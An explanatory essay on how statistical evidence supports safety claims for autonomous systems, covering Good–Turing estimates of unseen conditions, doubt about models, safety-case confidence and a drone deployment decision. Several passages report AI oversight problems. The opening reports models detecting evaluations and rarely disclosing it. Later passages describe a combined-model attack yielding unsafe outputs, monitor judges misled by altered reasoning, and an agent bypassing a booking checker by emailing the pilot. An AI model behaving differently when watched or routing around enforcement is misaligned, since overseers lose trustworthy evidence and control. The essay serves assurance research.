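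A language model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so its test runs may not resemble ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. If such suspicion improved a model's behaviour, only the remaining 40 of 1,000 failure-free test runs would be evidence about ordinary use, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 7.2%. Assessors could not simply pick out those 40 runs, because models often do not disclose their suspicions. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

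### What testers usually assume

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see how well they would work for agents that help commanders direct their forces. It identifies eight assumptions behind these practices and argues that agents weaken all of them.

| Testers usually assume that | Agents weaken this because |
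|---|---|
| A few tests can represent each class of behaviour | They put together their own sequences of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | They choose which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed | They can gain tools or helper agents after testing |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Small early differences can change every later step |
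| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | They accumulate memories without any declared change |
| The objective stays fixed | They split goals into smaller ones and reorder them |
| Tested components remain predictable when combined | They act on each other's untested outputs |
| A human supervisor can intervene | They can act too fast, or too obscurely, to follow |

Weighting by use starts with dividing behaviour into classes, and the review gives an example of how this can fail. An agent proposes to reassign two military units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The other is protecting the main force, and reassigning it would leave that force exposed an hour before its attack. A tester who put both proposals in a class called "unit reassignments" and checked only the first would miss the dangerous one.

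An agent's choice of sources can also confound a comparison between conditions. If the planning agent consults different websites when fog is forecast, a higher failure rate in fog might come from the weather or from the websites. Testers can record what the agent read and rerun the job with the same material, but the result then applies only to that material.

Combining agents can create failures that separate tests don't show. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's requests when used alone, but an attacker who used them together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time.

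### Narrow claims and broad ones

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. Narrower claims can be supportable if the methods behind them mature. These claims concern a bounded mission envelope, the correctness of the agent's steps as well as its final answer, rules that software enforces while the agent runs, or the measured variation between repeated runs.

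For the drone company, "the agent plans inspections safely" is a broad claim. A narrow one would be that the agent, with four named tools and its memory cleared after every job, books the wrong site or date on at most 5% of routine inspections of known bridges. If the company checks 59 such jobs, drawn at random from real requests, and finds no errors, it can make the narrow claim with 95% confidence, provided the agent behaves the same way when it is being checked as it does otherwise. The result wouldn't apply to unusual requests or to an agent that keeps its memory between jobs.

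The company could enforce its most important limits with a separate program. Suppose the program is meant to reject any booking when the forecast wind is too strong. If the agent attempts such a booking on 5% of jobs, and the program independently misses 1 in 1,000 of these attempts, a forbidden booking will get through on 1 job in 20,000. The claim then depends mostly on a simple program that engineers can test thoroughly. But this works only if every booking has to pass through the program. An agent that can also send emails might arrange the flight with the pilot directly.

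Checking the agent's steps is harder than checking a date. Companies can ask another language model to judge a record of the agent's work, but Richard and colleagues note that changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions can raise the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider these judges better suited to exploration than to certification.

If the agent has to keep its memory, the company can regularly give the same jobs to the working agent and to a frozen copy of the version it tested. A growing difference between their results would show that the test evidence is becoming less relevant, even if nobody has installed an update.

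The review's conclusion is plausible, but Richard and colleagues reasoned from how agents and testing methods work and ran no tests of their own. They had no access to classified programmes that may have solved some of these problems, and they left the assessment of human supervision for later research. The idea of a bounded mission envelope comes largely from driverless cars, whose makers can at least list road types, speeds and weather. Military planners also face opponents who will try to push an agent outside the envelope its testers declared.

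## Unlisted conditions, wrong models and the decision to deploy

A system can leave its declared operating envelope by accident. A drone inspecting a bridge may meet a kite string, sparks from a welder or a flock of starlings, none of which is among its twelve listed operating conditions. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal such gaps, because it distributes probability only among the hypotheses that someone wrote down.

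The drone's engineers once considered only two possible failure rates for strong wind with fog at dusk, 5% and 20%. Suppose damp gets into a sensor and the drone fails on 15 of its next 20 flights in those conditions. Bayes' rule would make the engineers practically certain that the rate is 20%, because so many failures are far more likely at 20% than at 5%. But a drone with a 20% failure rate would fail at least that often in only about one in 5.5 million such tests. The engineers have to check separately whether the data are plausible under even their best hypothesis.

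Gansch and Adee's *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* distinguishes ontological uncertainty, which concerns whatever a model leaves out, from aleatory uncertainty (chance in the world) and epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about a rate). Because ontological uncertainty comes from outside the model, the model's own margin of error does not include it.

### How often something new turns up

A record of past surprises can still show how often to expect new ones. Suppose the company logs 10,000 flying hours, notes the kind of condition in each hour, and finds 25 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of trials:

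$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{25}{10{,}000}=0.25\%$$

The drone therefore has about a 0.25% chance of meeting a kind of condition it has never met before in its next hour of flight. Ten drones each flying 40 hours a week would, between them, meet roughly one new kind a week.

This works because an hour would have surprised someone who had seen the other 9,999 if its kind occurs in none of them. That is true of exactly 25 hours, or 0.25%. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) shows that the estimate from *n* trials is right on average for a record one trial shorter, which makes almost no difference here. Any single estimate has random error. If ten kinds occurred exactly twice, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.12% to 0.38%.

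The method assumes that the trials are independent, that the mix of conditions stays the same, and that each hour is logged under the right kind of condition. The estimate also depends on how the company divides conditions into kinds. If the company described every hour in enough detail, no two would match and the estimate would be 100%. Engineers should therefore define the kinds before counting, using features that affect how the drone behaves.

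Independence often fails because conditions persist from one hour to the next. If every unusual condition lasts three hours, each appears in the log three times. No kind then appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero however many kinds have yet to appear. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) gives an example where conditions usually carry over from one trial to the next and there are far more kinds than trials. A fresh, independent trial has at least a 75% chance of being a new kind, but the Good–Turing estimate averages at most 25%. The paper's remedy is to exclude neighbouring hours when checking whether an hour's kind occurs elsewhere in the log. The error then shrinks as the log grows, at a rate that depends on how long conditions persist and not on how many kinds exist.

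New kinds that arrive together cause the opposite error. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, apply Good–Turing to software testing, where the "kinds" are pieces of code that a test runs. In their invented example, the hundredth test enters a rarely used branch, and the number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Counting the tests that contain at least one such piece, instead of the pieces, gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. On eight real programs, this correction reduced the median error to a fifth of Good–Turing's. Likewise, if a storm brings hail, flying branches and a radio failure within one hour, the drone company should count that as one surprising hour.

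Lee and Böhme treat a first failure as a new kind of event. For a program that has never failed, the chance of a new kind of event is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a failure. The limit may be very loose, since the drone could handle most new conditions without failing.

### When surprises keep coming

An environment can contain a few common surprises or an enormous number of rare ones. Statisticians call the second kind heavy-tailed. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a driverless car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In each, the car drives a billion test miles and its developers fix every kind of surprise they see. The last row of the table adds the count used in the Good–Turing estimate.

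| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | probably none left | 1.01 million |
| Kinds expected exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |

In the world with 100,000 kinds, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs make the car only 1% safer. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) uses this argument against relying on a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

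Good–Turing works well in both worlds. In the heavy-tailed one, it correctly gives 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million, so the developers could tell from their own log that the repairs had achieved little. They could not tell early on, because even if only 100 kinds of surprise existed, the first ten surprises would all be of different kinds 63% of the time.

Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can estimate the chance of something new to within a small percentage of its true value in every possible environment. Good–Turing can achieve this accuracy in heavy-tailed environments, where there are always many kinds that have been seen only once. It fails when, for example, each kind is half as common as the one before, because the answer then depends on a few kinds rare enough that they may or may not have been seen.

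What heavy tails strain is the attempt to look far ahead. To predict how many new kinds will appear in a further *t* times as many hours, Good and Toulmin extended the formula to

$$U(t)=tN_1-t^2N_2+t^3N_3-\cdots$$

where *N*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. If the drone's log has 25 kinds seen once, 10 seen twice, 4 seen three times and 2 seen four times, the next 5,000 hours (*t* = 0.5) should bring about 10 new kinds. The prediction is good up to a doubling of the data, and over that range *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that no method has a worst-case error less than half as large. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, show that better formulas can reach further, but only to a multiple of the data proportional to log *n*. For 10,000 hours, log *n* is about 9. A fleet that will fly 10 million hours needs a forecast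 a thousand times as long as its record, and the log cannot supply one without further assumptions about the environment.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 requires makers to show, with sufficient confidence, that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), if the distribution of these scenarios has a heavy tail, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any company can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards is good. The paper therefore treats monitoring after release as essential.

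### Doubt about the model

The conditions may all be familiar and the calculation still wrong, because the tests were easier than real use or the flights were not independent. Suppose the posterior probability of a claim is 99% if the statistical model is right, and the assessor is 95% sure that it is. Then

$$\Pr(H)=0.95\times0.99+0.05\times\Pr(H\mid\text{model wrong})$$

The assessor may have no idea what the last probability is. The claim has a probability of 94.05% if it is 0 and 99.05% if it is 1, so only 94.05% is guaranteed. More testing of the same kind could raise the 99% to 99.99%, but the guaranteed figure would stay below 95%. To do better, the assessor has to test the assumptions, for example by having a second team judge the flights again.

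Small doubts add up. If the assessor is 95% sure that the tests were representative, 95% sure that the judging was correct and 95% sure that nobody has changed the software, trust in the whole model could be as low as 85%, and the guaranteed figure falls to 84%.

The same reasoning applies to risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, write the overall risk as

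$$R=P_{ok}R_{ok}+(1-P_{ok})R_{\neg ok}$$

where *P*ₒₖ is the probability that the argument for safety is correct, *R*ₒₖ is the risk if it is, and *R*¬ₒₖ is the risk without it. Take a drone with a calculated risk of 1 crash in 10,000 flights, a 95% chance that the calculation is sound, and a risk of 1 in 100 otherwise. The overall risk is about 6 in 10,000, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

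An assessor who can't put any limit on the risk in that case has to assume that the system always fails. Bishop and colleagues show how demanding this assumption is. An expert who has doubt *x* about a failure probability of *y* can safely claim only *x* + *y* − *xy*. To claim 1 failure in 1,000 demands based on a belief in 1 in 10,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in that belief. A few tests can greatly improve the safe claim, because a system that nearly always fails would soon fail a test. With 99% confidence in a limit of 1 in 2,000, the safe claim is about 1 in 95 before any tests and about 1 in 1,750 after 50 tests without a failure. That improvement depends on the tests being representative, so it doesn't reduce doubts about whether they are.

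### A number for the whole safety argument

Engineers usually argue for the safety of a dangerous system with a safety case, also called an assurance case. This is a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims, the small claims support larger ones, and the top claim is that the system is safe enough. Safety engineers have debated since the 1990s whether to combine the probabilities of the small claims, if each has one, into a probability for the top claim.

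Those in favour of stating confidence as a number cite decisions made without one. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its software protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough, and settled on 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody could say how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed them to be. Bloomfield and Rushby add the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on precise risk estimates while engineers seriously doubted the seals in cold weather.

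In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) made the most thorough case against such techniques. Working at NASA, they examined twelve published methods and, for each, looked for a plausible-looking argument to which the method gave an absurd answer. They succeeded for nine. Two of the others had no worked example to build on, and the last had an unsuitable one.

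In one counterexample, a system is considered safe if engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list, so the safety claim depends on the list being complete. Yet cutting confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced the calculated confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another counterexample concerns methods that average confidence across claims. Two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if an engineer splits the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence. Averaging can also hide very low confidence in one claim, since nineteen claims at 99% and one at 5% average 94%.

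Bloomfield and Rushby reply in defence of Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that began with the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Reviewers must first try to defeat the argument, then judge whether it is logically sound, and they calculate a probability only if it passes. A list of hazards that is almost certainly incomplete would fail before the calculation, as would the claim at 5%. In less extreme cases, reviewers multiply their confidence in the list by their confidence in the rest of the argument, so 85% and 90% give 76.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the ten-part example contrived, because splitting one test campaign into ten should leave less confidence in each part.

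That settles the point about the hazard list, but the reply about splitting is weaker because it relies on assessors to lower their figures by the right amount, and the arithmetic doesn't make them do so. Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed their rules for combining confidence. They used to multiply the confidence in all the supporting claims or add up the doubts. For twenty claims at 99%, multiplying gives only 82% confidence and adding the doubts gives only 80%. They now reserve these rules for special cases because large arguments always received low confidence, whatever their quality. The right rule depends on why an argument has several parts, and choosing it takes judgement.

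The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Graydon and Holloway object to using unvalidated numbers to justify putting a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers mainly to find weak points, compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI models, takes the same position. According to the paper, a reliable absolute probability for a whole argument is probably not yet achievable, but comparisons should be useful. A posterior from counted flights has a much firmer basis than a probability for the entire safety case, and a report to a decision-maker should present them separately.

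### Proofs, design evidence and monitors

Test probabilities usually support one part of such an argument, as shown in the templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl. For a sensor that relies on machine learning, one branch of the argument covers real and simulated trials, and another covers how engineers developed and checked the sensor, including its training data. The templates also place a safety monitor around the sensor, with three guards that check the environment, the health of the equipment and the vehicle's behaviour.

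Separate branches can support each other. If trials and design evidence each leave a 10% doubt about the same claim, and the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 1%, but it could still be 10% if both branches rest on the same mistaken requirement.

A proof and a test often supply different premises. The drone's engineers might prove that its software always backs away when the measured distance to the bridge falls below 5 metres. The proof assumes the reading is right. Tests might give 95% confidence that the rangefinder is dangerously wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights. Together, the proof and the tests would give at most 95% confidence that a wrong reading brings the drone too close on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights.

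For whole vehicles, Koopman recommends the same arrangement as for the booking agent, with a simple "checker" enforcing limits on a complicated "doer". This works for planning and control, but his presentation offers no equivalent for perception based on machine learning, because a checker can't protect a cyclist it doesn't detect.

Sizewell B combined all of these. The reactor had a simpler hardware system that could also shut it down, so the plant's safety case could rest on the weaker claim for the software. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 on the basis of the production process and extensive analysis of the code. Representative testing, done only after licensing, supported the figure with high confidence.

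### Whether to fly in the hard condition

A probability does not settle a decision until someone weighs the two possible mistakes. If accepting a bad system costs *A* and rejecting a good one costs *B*, accepting is better when the probability that the system is good exceeds

$$\frac{A}{A+B}$$

Requiring 95% confidence therefore makes sense if wrongly accepting a claim is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. In strong wind with fog at dusk, the claim that the drone fails on at most 5% of flights has a probability of about 2% under the uniform prior. Accepting it would be reasonable only if wrongly rejecting it were about 50 times as bad as wrongly accepting it.

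Suppose the operator expects 1,000 jobs a year, 100 of them in this condition. A completed flight earns $1,000. A failure, with no safety pilot to take over, costs $9,000 in damage. Flying is profitable on average if the failure rate is below 10%. With three failures in 20 flights, the expected rate under the uniform prior is 18.2%, so flights in this condition lose an average of $818 each. In the other eleven conditions, the expected rate is 1.9% and flights make an average of $808 each.

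The company can fly in this condition anyway, exclude it, or pay for more tests. Forty more flights with a safety pilot would cost $500 each, or $20,000 in total. The company would then fly in this condition only if at most two of the forty failed, because a third failure would put the expected failure rate back above 10%. The chance of two or fewer failures is about 10%.

The choice of prior also matters. If the engineers treat the twelve conditions as members of one population with failure rates around 5%, as they did earlier, the expected rate in the hard condition is exactly 10%. They would then accept after up to three failures in the forty flights.

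| Choice for one year's 100 flights | Expected result, uniform prior | Expected result, shared population |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | −$81,800 | $0 |
| Exclude the condition | $0 | $0 |
| Test 40 more times, then decide | −$18,800 | −$7,000 |

For one year, excluding the condition is at least as good as any other option under either prior. Over a longer contract, the tests become worthwhile if more than about 155 flights follow them under the shared-population prior, or about 1,650 under the uniform prior. Testing is most useful when the decision is close, and whether it is close here depends on the prior.

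Narrowing the envelope works only if the drone or its operator can recognise the excluded condition. If they miss it on 5 of the 100 flights in that condition and wrongly cancel 9 of the 900 good flights, the mistakes cost about $11,400 a year, far less than the $81,800 the company would lose by flying everywhere. Conditions with no test flights, such as rain, should also stay outside the envelope. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, says it applies this principle in its Bayesian assessment, where a lack of evidence counts against release.

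Unlisted conditions hardly affect this calculation. At 0.25% an hour, a twenty-minute flight has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of meeting one. Even if every such encounter ended in failure, the expected value of a flight would fall by only about $8. But if a crash could kill someone and the company valued that loss at $10 million, the expected loss would be over $8,000 a flight, and the company would need much better evidence about how the drone behaves in unlisted conditions.

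People under the bridge have not agreed to share the company's risks, so a regulator or customer may set a limit that applies regardless of profit, as the customer's 5% limit does. The hard condition has a 2% chance of meeting that limit with the uniform prior and a 13% chance with the shared population, so the company should exclude the condition even if flights there became more profitable.

### Have such probabilities proved right?

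An assessor is well calibrated if the claims they give a probability of 95% turn out to be true about 95% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this every day. For autonomous systems, no published study seems to have collected the probabilities assessors stated before deployment and compared them with later failures.

There is little evidence on whole safety arguments. Graydon and Holloway found an empirical assessment for only two of their twelve methods, and neither involved later failures. In one, 31 master's students rated parts of arguments on a five-point scale. Their ratings differed from the method's by about one point, roughly as much as their own ratings varied when they rated the same argument again. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after a presentation, that the method would make assessments more accurate. Sizewell B's later tests supported the claim made for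 its software, but one success can't show whether such claims are usually right, especially as nobody had assigned this one a probability.

Researchers have checked forecasts of more common events, such as the disk failures and harmful replies discussed earlier, but they were testing statistical models, not an assessor's decision that a system was ready.

A proper check of an assessor's calibration would need many claims. Suppose an assessor's 95% claims are true only 85% of the time. Among 100 such claims, there is a 94% chance that ten or more are false, compared with 3% for a well-calibrated assessor. With 20 claims, chance could easily hide the difference. The claims must also be modest enough for later use to settle them, which rules out claims about failure rates of one in a billion hours. Systems that an assessor rejects never enter service, so nobody learns how many rejections were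 mistaken, and developers change accepted systems as soon as they fail.

Monitoring can provide some of the data. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists checking the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release as one of the tasks after launch. The drone company could start by checking its priors. Under independent uniform priors, each of the eleven clean conditions has about an even chance of another 50 flights without a failure, and the chance of this happening in all eleven is about 1 in 1,800. If it did happen, the company would have strong evidence that those priors were too pessimistic, and could correct them before assessing its next drone.
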